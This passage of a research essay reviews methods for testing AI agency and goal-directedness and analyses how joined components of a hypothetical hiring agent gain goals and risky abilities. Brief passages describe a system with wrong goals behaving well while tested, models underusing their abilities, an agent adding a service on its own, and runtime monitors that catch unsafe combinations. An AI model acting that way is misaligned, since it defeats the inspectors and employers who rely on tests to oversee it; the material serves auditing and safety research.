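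Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and coloured balloons. It classified the triangle as a device when it ran in circles or turned at each wall, and as an agent when it went straight to a balloon. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because it was unlikely to reach the balloon by accident. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the result depended on the observer's assumptions. An agent description that allowed for a change of goal fitted the path much better than the device description, but one that assumed a fixed goal fitted it worse.

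When a triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method also gave it a 92% chance of being a device. Neither the agent description nor the device description predicted those moves well, but the formula has no third option. An inspector using it would need to check how well each description fits before trusting the comparison.

### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies two faults in this approach. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is too simple for a goal to describe it more briefly. A calculation based only on what a system actually does can also make luck look like purpose. For example, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water.

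"Discovering Agents" tests whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In its example, a mouse can go left or right on an icy floor. The mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. A mouse that aims right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and one that aims left gets it 30% of the time. The experimenters then put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If it starts aiming left, it passes. A clockwork mouse that always runs right would have got the cheese just as often before the change, but it fails the test because it doesn't adapt.

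The test can also separate goals from means. The mouse should respond to changes in the ice, because the ice affects where it ends up. But if the experimenters arrange for the cheese to arrive wherever the mouse goes, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on. Because the thermostat does not adapt, it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. A training process adapts to a changed environment, but the policy it produces generally does not, because the policy is frozen once training ends.

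The hiring system's model has frozen parameters, but it can still adapt in the relevant sense because it reads new text at every step. If the e-mail service reports that an invitation has bounced, for example, the model may look in the memory for another address. The fixed cut-off would not adapt to anything, although the builder might rewrite it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) similarly makes adaptation one of three conditions for "functional agency".

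The test's mathematical guarantees rest on the strong assumptions that agents always choose the best available policy and that experimenters can make the necessary changes in a way the system can learn about. The test would mistake a clumsy agent that fails to notice the moved cheese for a non-agent.

### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no answer with a measure of how much better an observer predicts a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse chooses between two directions and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. A random guess gives each direction a probability of one half, which has a natural logarithm of −0.69. The best prediction based on the goal gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8, and the logarithm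 of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choice averages −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero.

The measure gives a high score for success only when success is hard to achieve. In one experiment, a system that moved perfectly scored lower as the researchers enlarged its target area. The same principle applies to hiring. If 150 of the 200 applicants are qualified, a system that picks ten at random will get ten qualified people about one time in twenty. If only 20 are qualified, it will practically never do so, and a perfect shortlist is strong evidence that the system is selecting for qualifications.

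A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because avoiding it so reliably is not chance either. A high score therefore shows that a system's choices are closely tied to an outcome, but someone still has to check whether the system seeks or avoids that outcome.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer measures. MacDermott and colleagues point out that almost any system looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be pointless. If the observer leaves out the outcome a system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. For example, an inspector who recorded applicants' qualifications but not how quickly they answered e-mail could easily miss a system's preference for quick repliers.

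### What the measurements show about language models

A system may also miss a goal because it lacks the ability to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared each model with what its own abilities should have allowed:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

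Researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic a set of simulated blocks to measure and stack. The measurements were noisy, and the models knew that repeating them would help. The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing each part of a task separately. They then scored the model by where its result fell between what random choices would produce and what its abilities should allow. For example, if random choices produce a tower 15 cm high and the model's abilities should allow 19 cm, a tower of 17 cm scores 0.5.

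Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait of each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still did not fully use its abilities.

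These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method also covers only the goal in the instructions. A model trained to finish quickly may stop measuring early because it is pursuing that goal instead, in which case a low score would not mean that it lacks goals.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for false goals as well as weak ones. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, navigate mazes drawn in text. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference to the model's performance, as one would expect if it was heading for the goal rather than repeating familiar patterns. When the maze had a locked door, the model fetched the key and opened the door every time.

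The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of the model's mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. An observer who saw only those moves might conclude that the model wanted keys.

Arghal and colleagues also trained a separate program to reconstruct the maze, as the model represented it, from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction was blurred, but on average 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal were therefore probably errors about where things were, which is a good reason to look inside a system where possible. However, simple changes to the internal activity did not reliably change the model's moves,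 so the researchers have not shown that the reconstructed maze causes those moves.

What a model writes about its goals is weaker evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans that models wrote while playing the board game Risk. Gemini mentioned the goal that wins the game in 58.5% of its plans, compared with 3.1% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. Turns that included a mention gained more territory on average, about 5.2 compared with 4.1. But Gemini also mentioned the goal more often once it held more territory, so its success may partly explain the mentions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found a consistent gap between what a range of recent models say they prefer and what they do, although it did not test the most advanced models. An inspector should therefore not accept a model's own account of its aims, whether reassuring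 or alarming.

### Four choices behind every verdict

All these tests need someone to decide what to measure. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that this is unavoidable, because any verdict on agency depends on four choices. They call a set of such choices a reference frame, a term from physics, where a passenger's speed depends on whether it is measured against the train or the ground. The table applies their four choices to the version of the hiring system that only writes a list.

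| Choice | A choice that makes it look like a tool | A choice that makes it look like an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary: what is inside the system | The software, whose output is a list | The software and the recruiter, whose output is invitations and rejections |
| Causal variables: which causes and effects to track | Résumés, scores and places on the list | Also who gets an invitation and who replies |
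| Goal: what counts as pursuing one | Finding another way when the usual one fails | Any behaviour that a goal describes well, such as putting the best-qualified first |
| Adaptation: which changes count | Only changes to the model's trained parameters | Any change in the output when the input changes |

None of these choices is absurd. Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary problem with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. For some purposes the stick is part of the person feeling the way with it, and for others it is an object in the hand. Their example for goals is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. An observer could say that its goal is a room at 20 degrees, so without a rule about which goals are meaningful, everything has a goal.

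The boundary matters most for the hiring system. Suppose applicants stop answering e-mailed invitations. If the boundary excludes the recruiter, the list-making software fails Kenton's test because it keeps producing the same list. If the boundary includes the recruiter, the system passes because the recruiter notices the empty calendar and starts telephoning people. But we learn almost nothing about the software from that second result, since a recruiter working with a pencil would pass too. Kenton and colleagues found a related problem with their method. When a person and a robot assistant share a goal, it attributes all their decisions to one agent.

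The test produces more useful results when the inspector leaves the recruiter outside the boundary of the system being tested. The version that sends e-mail can pass the test for agency on its own, by inviting the next people on the list when nobody replies. If the builder adds an approval screen, the inspector can treat the recruiter as part of the system's surroundings and plant fictitious applicants to see how many bad recommendations get past the recruiter. An inspector can also draw the boundary around a group of AI systems and test whether they act as one agent.

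### Whether agency is only a matter of perspective

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that Abel's view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises the difficulty that if a system needs an outside agent to draw its boundary, that agent needs another to draw its own, and so on without end.

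Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, which is the conclusion Kagan and colleagues want to avoid. They argue that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A tennis player's behaviour may fit "win the match" and "win it in under an hour" equally well. Another is that the calculations soon become unmanageable when several agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, an observer can't interpret one mouse's move without knowing what it expects the other to do.

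Kagan and colleagues propose classifying systems by how they process information. Systems in the lowest class react to each input without memory, as a simple thermostat does. Those in the middle class have memory but follow fixed rules, and in the highest class the system's own past activity changes the rules. They regard membership of the highest class as necessary for agency, though not sufficient. This test would stop an inspector from being fooled by behaviour that merely looks purposeful, but the result still depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The model in the hiring system has fixed parameters, so on its own it probably falls short of the highest class. With the memory included, earlier decisions affect later ones, and the whole system arguably belongs to that class. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries are unclear when one system operates inside another.

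A better reply is that a law can fix the perspective by stating its purpose. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and traffic law measures it against the road because the law is about collisions on roads. A law meant to protect applicants from unchecked mistakes could similarly draw the system's boundary around everything that happens between the arrival of an application and the answer, except the people whose review is in question. The variables would be who gets an interview and who gets a rejection, and any change in those outcomes during use would count as adaptation.

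This fits the advice of Kenton and colleagues, who recommend choosing variables that people care about and that experimenters can both measure and change. It also offers one answer to how to choose a frame, which Abel and colleagues leave open. The endless regress is a problem for a theory of how agency arises in nature, but a legislature can end it by choosing the frame in the statute.

The drawback is that one system may be an agent under one law and a tool under another. US law already answers the question of who acted in this way, as *Mobley* and *Amazon* illustrate. But the legislature or regulator would have to set the frame before anyone ran a test. Otherwise the builder would choose a boundary that excludes the e-mail service, and a rejected applicant's lawyer would choose one that includes the whole company.

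### What an inspector could do with the tests

An inspector would have to test the whole hiring system in use. *Position* (2026) argues that the right unit for evaluation is the agent in its environment, because testing the model alone is no longer enough. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) similarly treats a single reply as evidence about a model's behaviour, and as agent behaviour only when it is part of an unfolding task or a setting where it has consequences. The inspector would therefore run a copy of the hiring system on fictitious applicants, from the first résumé to the last booked interview.

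With such a copy, the inspector could investigate a specific suspicion, such as the preference for people who answer e-mail quickly:

1. Create pairs of applicants with equally good résumés but different reply times in the memory, and see who gets invited.
2. If the quick repliers do better, change the set-up so that reply times no longer affect how fast the interview slots fill, and make sure the system has this information.
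3. Run the test again. If the preference disappears, quick replies were a means of filling the slots. If it remains, it is a habit or a separate goal.

The builder would need to know whether the behaviour is a means to the instructed goal or a habit the model learned in training, because the remedies differ. If the model behaves this way because it was told to fill the slots as fast as possible, the builder could correct the behaviour by changing that instruction. A habit learned in training would probably persist under the new instruction.

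A clean result would be much less informative than a bad one, because the inspector can test only for goals that somebody has thought of. Arghal and colleagues also warn that a system with the wrong goals might behave well during a test because doing so serves those goals. Results also may not carry over to new conditions. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations, so a result from one employer might not hold at another with different applicants.

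The tests don't supply a legal threshold either. The maximum goal-directedness score rises with the number of decisions and options, so an inspector can't compare a mouse's score of 0.19 with the score of a system that handles 200 applicants. The experiments with balloons, blocks and mazes are also far simpler than a commercial product with six suppliers.

Even a perfect test of agency would not measure harm. The fixed cut-off would count as a device under Orseau's calculation and fail Kenton's test for agency, no matter how many good applicants it rejected.

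## How joined components gain goals and abilities that none has alone

The hiring system that sends e-mail can pass a test for agency that its memory, parser and e-mail service would each fail, because the loop between these parts keeps the system working towards a goal. Its combined permissions also let it do things that no single permission allows, such as telling a stranger about an applicant's illness. A rule that classifies each part separately will miss both the goal and the new abilities.

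### What the loop adds to the model

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a position paper from IBM Research, sets three conditions for *functional agency*. The system must generate actions towards an objective, using information from its environment. It must have some model of how actions lead to outcomes. And it must adapt when that relationship changes, so that it keeps making progress. The paper treats all three as matters of degree.

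By the paper's grading, a language model chooses its responses based on the whole conversation, but its model of outcomes is only a set of correlations between prompts and responses. The second grade dates from 2025 and is probably too low for current models. But even a model that understood cause and effect perfectly could not detect that an invitation had bounced without other software.

| Condition | What the hiring system's model does alone | What the other parts add |
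|---|---|---|
| Generating actions | Writes a request, such as "invite applicant 14" | The orchestration code runs the request, and the e-mail service delivers the invitation |
| Modelling outcomes | Knows from its training that most invitations get replies | The e-mail service reports what happened to this one, and the memory keeps the report |
| Adapting | Writes a different request if the text it reads has changed | The orchestration code puts the bounced message into that text |

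Suppose the employer wants ten interviews booked by Friday, and four of the first ten applicants have already found other jobs. The builder could assemble the system in stages:

1. The model alone writes ten invitations, and nobody receives them.
2. With orchestration code that runs requests but returns no results, ten invitations go out. The model never learns about the four refusals, so the system stops at six interviews.
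3. If the code also returns results, the model can react to a refusal. But the replies arrive over several days, and without a memory the model can't tell how many people it has already invited. It may book twelve interviews or stop at seven.
4. With the memory, the system counts the acceptances, invites four more people and stops at ten.

By the fourth stage, the system pursues a goal for days and works around setbacks. The employer supplies this goal as a line of text, and the orchestration code includes it in the model's input at every step.

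Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe this in the language of control engineering. In simplified form, each step has two parts:

action = model(whatever the software shows it of the current state)

new state = software(old state, action, result)

On its own the model is "open-loop", meaning it acts without feedback, like a lawn sprinkler on a timer that runs in the rain. The software can show the model that an invitation bounced, but the model still has to produce a better next step than sending the same invitation again. Adaptation and recovery from errors therefore depend on both, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that these are properties of the software and not of the model.

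Joined systems can also acquire goals that no person set. In the IBM paper's example, one AI system breaks up a task and hands part of it to another. If the hiring system's model asked a second model to find applicants who answer quickly, the second model's goal would come from software. The employer's original instruction limits such subgoals to some extent, but the paper argues that this limit weakens as the chain of handovers gets longer.

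### The same model in different software

If the surrounding software supplies part of a system's agency, changing that software should change what the same model can do. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested this by combining each of three models with three versions of the software and having each combination attempt 100 programming tasks twice. The minimal version had no retries or checks. The improved version retried failed calls and kept the model's input short and relevant. The full version also checked each step and could return to an earlier state.

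| Model | Minimal software | Improved software | Full software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the software moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one software version moved the score by 2.5 to 5. A different model came first in each column. But the researchers chose three models with similar scores, which makes the choice of model look less important than it usually is. Some differences are also tiny, such as Kimi K2.6's lead over GPT-5.4 in the middle column, which was one attempt in 200.

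Zhang, Xu and colleagues also cite larger gaps from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project that runs many models in the same software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of another set of programming tasks in software designed for programming and 34% in general-purpose software. For GPT-5, the figures were 46% and 12%.

The effect also appears outside programming. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five models questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly in a simple loop and 84% in software that made it plan, act and then review its progress. These figures exclude attempts affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models, and counting those attempts as wrong answers reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. The simple loop also had a different set of connected services,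 so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the loop from that of the services. This matters little for the question of what a model can do alone, since neither is part of the model.

Starace also measured recovery from failed calls, which is close to the IBM paper's condition of adaptation. When a call to a connected service failed during a harder question, the simple loop still reached the right answer 38% of the time across the five models. The version with planning and review did so 57% of the time and made fewer than half as many calls.

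Other results suggest that the effect is smaller for some models and tasks. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points on Starace's harder questions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collected published scores for the same models in different software. Scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's own report on its model, says the model's abilities transfer well between different software and attributes this to varied training data. However, on Starace's harder questions, Opus 4.7 depended on its software more than Anthropic's two smaller models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend on it less.

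How consistently different software ranks the same models also depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) gave estimates of this consistency that ranged from 0.15 on a test of web browsing to 0.85 on a test of reproducing research. Small experiments can exaggerate the differences between software. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's average score on 15 customer-service tasks fell from 0.667 to 0.400 when the software changed, but chance variation between single runs was about half as large as that fall.

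On average, safety scores seem to depend less on the surrounding software. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals, with about 60,000 scored answers. Two kinds of software each lowered the combined score by 0.8 points. A third, which splits a question among several copies of the model and merges their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. It often dropped the multiple-choice options when it split the question, so most copies answered a slightly different question from the one asked. As with the parser that drops an applicant's medical leave, ordinary software lost information before the model saw it.

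The average also hid opposite effects. On sycophancy, the splitting software made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. However, the models only answered questions in these tests, so the results can't show what happens when the surrounding software also lets a model send e-mail.

### Why every supplier can deny making an agent

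The suppliers' statements about the hiring system are true because each describes one part separately from the loop. The e-mail company's service does nothing until somebody calls it. The IBM paper likewise says that connected services "have no agency" and need explicit instructions. The memory records that four applicants declined, but it would not invite anyone else. The model developer can point out that its tests don't show how the model will perform in unfamiliar software.

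Even the orchestration code seems harmless by itself. It may be a few hundred lines with no reference to warehouses or applicants, and it would carry out the requests of any model the builder connected to it. But the builder chose to feed each part's output into the next, so it cannot truthfully deny that its product chooses applicants, even though its code alone does not.

The model developer's denial is less convincing than the e-mail company's. A builder could replace the e-mail service with a competitor's and notice no difference, whereas a better model can improve the system more than any change to the software. In the survey's figures, Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 did better with their worst software than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with its best. The model developer therefore contributes much more to the system's agency than the e-mail company does, even if the law divides their duties on other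 grounds.

### Two safe permissions that make a leak possible

Permission to read candidate records is harmless if no data can leave the system, and permission to send e-mail outside the company is harmless if the sender has no access to private information. A system with both permissions can send an applicant's medical history to a stranger.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models this with rules of the form "a system that has all of these abilities also has that one". To find everything a system can do, a program starts with the set of abilities that the builder provided, A, and applies the rules until nothing new appears:

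C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ plus every ability whose preconditions are all in Cᵢ

The final set is the *closure* of A. A counts as safe if its closure contains no forbidden abilities. The smallest interesting case has one rule, "read and send together give disclose", and one forbidden ability, "disclose".

| Abilities at the start | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Read | Yes |
| Send | Send | Yes |
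| Read, send | Read, send, disclose | No |

This case is enough to prove Spera's main theorem, that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. An inspector could correctly approve the memory and the e-mail service separately and still have approved a system that can leak.

The theorem depends on rules with more than one precondition. If every rule had just one, the joined system could reach only what at least one of its parts could reach alone, so checking each part separately would be enough.

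Checking every pair of abilities can also miss a forbidden one. Suppose the hiring system can search old applications, extract job dates and rank applicants. Any two of these abilities are safe together. With all three, the first round of the closure combines searching and extracting, which lets the system find gaps in employment. The second round combines finding gaps with ranking, which lets it mark people down for having been ill, and that is forbidden.

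Removing an ability from a safe set never makes the set unsafe, so a builder can break up a dangerous combination by removing any one of its members. But a hiring system that can't read records or can't send e-mail is of little use, so a builder who wants to keep both abilities has to restrict how the system may use them together. The closure shows that a leak is possible but doesn't show how often leaks happen.

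### How common joint dependencies are

Spera looked for such joint dependencies in 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several services. The tasks came from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench. Joint dependencies appeared in 383 tasks, or 42.6% (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

These figures measure dependencies, not harms. Most joint dependencies are probably as harmless as the one in the paper's example, a travel service that needs a customer's profile and the available flights and hotels before it can calculate the best price. The result shows that many tasks have the structure in which part-by-part checks can fail, but not how often they do.

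An automatic rule identified the dependencies in the ToolBench tasks. Two people labelled a tenth of those tasks by hand and agreed with each other fairly well, but the confidence interval doesn't account for errors in the rule. The same team processed both collections, and its planned replication on two others was unfinished when the paper appeared.

Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the method, so there is a commercial interest in the problem being common. Spera acknowledges that little of the mathematics is new. Logicians already knew that safe sets can combine into unsafe ones, and security researchers have studied for decades how an attacker can gain access by combining permissions. The paper's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents. Anyone can check the theorem from the three-line table.

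### Updates that are unsafe only together

Agents whose software changes while they are in use provide better evidence of actual failures. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, studied agents that update their own memory, instructions, skills and connected services. In their example, one update adds Bob to the group of people who may see bank accounts, and another adds a new account to the list of accounts. Each change is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

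For each pair of updates, the researchers ran the same request four times: with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They kept a pair only if the first three runs were safe and the agent could still do its task with either update alone. Any violation with both updates therefore had to come from the combination.

| Set of tests | Usable pairs | Pairs unsafe only together | Usable triples | Triples unsafe only together |
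|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Too few to test | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

In the 18 unsafe triples, as in the example of the employment gaps, each update had been safe alone and in every pair. The updates came from existing methods for improving agents, and nobody was attacking the system.

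The percentages don't estimate how often this happens in products, which the researchers say was not their aim. All the banking tests used variations on one refund calculation request, with a pool of only eleven updates. Everything ran on one fairly small model, Qwen3-32B. A more careful model might notice the problem and refuse, or a more capable one might find more ways to combine the updates.

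The builder of the hiring system could easily cause such a failure. It might first allow applicants' notes about medical appointments to be stored in memory so that the system can reschedule interviews. A few months later, it might instruct the model to include relevant background when writing to referees. Each change could pass its own test, but together they could lead the system to tell a former boss that an applicant has cancer.

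### The order of the parts

Two systems with identical parts and permissions can behave differently if information passes through them in a different order. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, tested this with invented credit applications. They had one model act as a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager, with fixed instructions for each role. Each role read the application and everything the earlier roles had written, and the last one made the decision. They ran the same 5,760 applications each time, changing only the order of the roles.

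| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

With the small Llama model, the order of the roles could affect an applicant's chances more than anything in the application did. Approval rates were lower when the risk manager or the regulator came first, and higher when the consumer advocate or the data scientist did. With the larger models, the roles agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors, so the first opinion usually decided the case.

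The researchers also had the four roles judge each application separately, then used a fifth call to the model to combine their answers. This removed the effect of order, but the small model approved 98.3% of applicants, including 95% of those with poor credit. The large Llama model still distinguished between good and poor credit.

Bajaj and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how the parts interact and not on model size, but their results don't support the claim about size. The range of approval rates shrank from 59 points to about 21 in the larger models, and only the small model approved nearly everyone. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. For example, the main text gives a 14-point range for the large Llama model, but the full results show 21.7. All the models are old by 2026 standards, and the paper tests only credit decisions. Still, a 21-point range is far too large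 for loan decisions.

A list of parts and permissions would not reveal this problem. Spera's closure would be the same for all 24 orders, because it depends only on which abilities are present. In the hiring system, the model might read the résumé before or after looking up earlier applications. If it first learns that the employer rejected the applicant last year, it may read this year's résumé less generously.

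### Contracts between components

Engineers who build cars and aircraft also have to join parts from many suppliers, and they use a method called *contract-based design* to keep the whole safe. Each component has a technical specification, or contract, that states what its surroundings must supply (the *assumption*) and what the component will do if they supply it (the *guarantee*). These contracts are different from the legal agreements that the EU AI Act requires between companies, although a legal agreement could include them.

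A component fulfils its contract if everything it can do either satisfies the guarantee or happens only when the assumption is false. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that another service supplies valid authorisation, and guarantees that the agent pays only within the authorised limit. If the other service supplies the wrong limit, the agent can pay out too much without breaking its contract.

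The contracts therefore have to fit together, with each part's guarantee providing what another part assumes. For the hiring system, three contracts could prevent the leak:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Every stored record has the right applicant's number | It returns only the records of the applicant named in the request |
| Orchestration code | The memory returns one applicant's records | It starts a new text for each message, with that applicant's records and no one else's, and labels the message with the same number |
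| E-mail service | Every message has the number of the applicant it concerns | It delivers the message only to the address stored under that number |

With these contracts, the system can still read records and send e-mail, but it can't send one applicant's history to another, no matter what the model writes. The model doesn't need a contract, which matters because no supplier can guarantee what a language model will write. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes a similar approach. It isolates the agent so that the guarantees apply to any agent in the same surroundings, and it combines guarantees that come with the separate modules. With such guarantees, a builder could replace the model without proving everything again.

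The theory also defines a combined contract for the joined parts. According to *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (2024), any components that fulfil the separate contracts must together fulfil the combined one. Any surroundings that the combined contract allows must also, together with either component, provide what the other component assumes. *Pacti* (2023) describes software that can calculate the combined specification from the separate ones. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) tracks which guarantees depend on which, since a component can rely on a neighbouring part or on an assumption about the whole system. If the memory's supplier changed its product, the builder could use this record to find the guarantees that no longer hold.

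This doesn't contradict Spera's theorem, because the contracts restrict how the system uses its permissions together. But Spera points out that such methods check a fixed combination of parts against a property specified in advance. In the smallest case, reading and sending could both work as promised and still allow the leak, because neither promise covers it. Likewise, the parser and the ranking function could both fulfil their contracts, but those contracts would protect ill applicants only if somebody had included a requirement about illness.

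Some promises also need a deadline before software can check whether they have been broken. Suppose a contract says that any applicant who asks for a human review must eventually get one. Software that watches the agent can report that the review is still pending, but it can never show that the promise is broken, because the review might happen tomorrow. If the contract requires the review within five working days, the software can detect a missed deadline.

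Even a proof that every part fulfils its contract covers only the system's description of the world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the example of a payment that is within budget according to the records, although the service may have charged extra fees. Similarly, the e-mail service could prove that it used the address stored for applicant 14, but not that the applicant still reads that inbox or that an ex-husband has no access to it.

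### What it costs to check the whole system

Once someone has written down the rules, a computer can quickly check one fixed system for forbidden combinations. The time needed to calculate a closure grows only in proportion to the size of the list of abilities and rules, so a computer could recheck the hiring system whenever the builder adds a service. Writing the rules is harder, because someone has to know that reading and sending together allow disclosure.

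Listing every dangerous combination in advance can take far longer. If a forbidden act has ten preconditions and the system has two separate ways to meet each, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, smallest dangerous combinations. Spera also claims that deciding whether a given set is one of these combinations is coNP-complete, which would mean that a fast method probably doesn't exist. This appears to be wrong, because a program can calculate the closure of the whole set, then again with each ability left out in turn. If the whole set is unsafe and every reduced set is safe, the whole set is one of the smallest dangerous combinations.

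Testing behaviour costs more than calculating closures, since someone has to run the system. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give a formula for the number of combinations. If a system has three kinds of component, with n versions or entries of each, the number that involve at least two kinds is:

3n² + n³

Ten of each gives 1,300 combinations, and one more memory entry adds 120. Testing different orders also takes many runs. The four roles in the credit experiment had 24 possible orders, which meant 138,240 decisions for each model tested on all of them. Six parts that could run in any order would have 720 possible orders.

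An alternative is to check actions while the system runs. In the experiments on software updates, checking every action added between 80 and 140 seconds to each task and stopped 42 of the 43 unsafe pairs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also built a monitor that predicts which components might interact badly and checks an action only when all of those components are involved. It added 20 to 33 seconds and stopped 40 of the 43. A delay of that length hardly matters when sending a rejection letter.

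The builder could save effort by allowing fewer combinations. It could keep the model that writes to referees from accessing the memory, and fix the order in which the system reads documents. It could also have the orchestration code block any service that has no contract, such as the background-check service that the agent found on its own.

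## When a group of AI systems behaves as one agent

Contracts between components only help if someone chose the components. AI systems can also form groups that nobody designed, by reading one another's messages or using the same database. Suppose 300 employers buy hiring systems from different builders, and all the systems use one candidate database. Each system records its rejections there and reads the others' rejections. If one system rejects the applicant whose medical leave the parser dropped, another may count that rejection against her, and a third may count both. After a month she can't get an interview with any of the 300 employers, although no employer decided to exclude her.

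If several AI systems reject the same person, an observer might say that they are blacklisting her. This attributes a goal to the group and may be wrong, because systems that only copy one another could produce the same rejections.

### Group abilities and group goals

A group can have abilities and goals that none of its members has. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) treats new abilities and new goals as separate dangers and illustrates both with termites. A colony has the ability to build a mound, but a single termite doesn't. We can also predict what the colony will do by assuming it is trying to build a mound, but the same assumption predicts a single termite's behaviour badly. In Dennett's sense, the colony therefore has a goal that the termite lacks.

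A group of AI systems can gain an ability without gaining a goal. Separate systems that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals could together design dangerous compounds, but they might have no goal until someone gave them one. Likewise, a hiring system that can both read records and send e-mail gains the ability to leak those records. Hammond and colleagues illustrate an emergent goal with hypothetical moderation programs on a social network. Each program only increases engagement or filters out posts that users dislike, but together they steadily shift users' political views, as if one agent were steering them.

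An inspector can sometimes remove a dangerous ability from a group of AI systems by removing one permission, but if the group has a goal, the other members may find another way to reach it.

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no group of advanced AI agents that had shown collective agency. They called discussion of the subject "necessarily quite speculative" and relied on simpler cases, such as a swarm of small construction robots that built large structures without central control.

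### A company as a group agent

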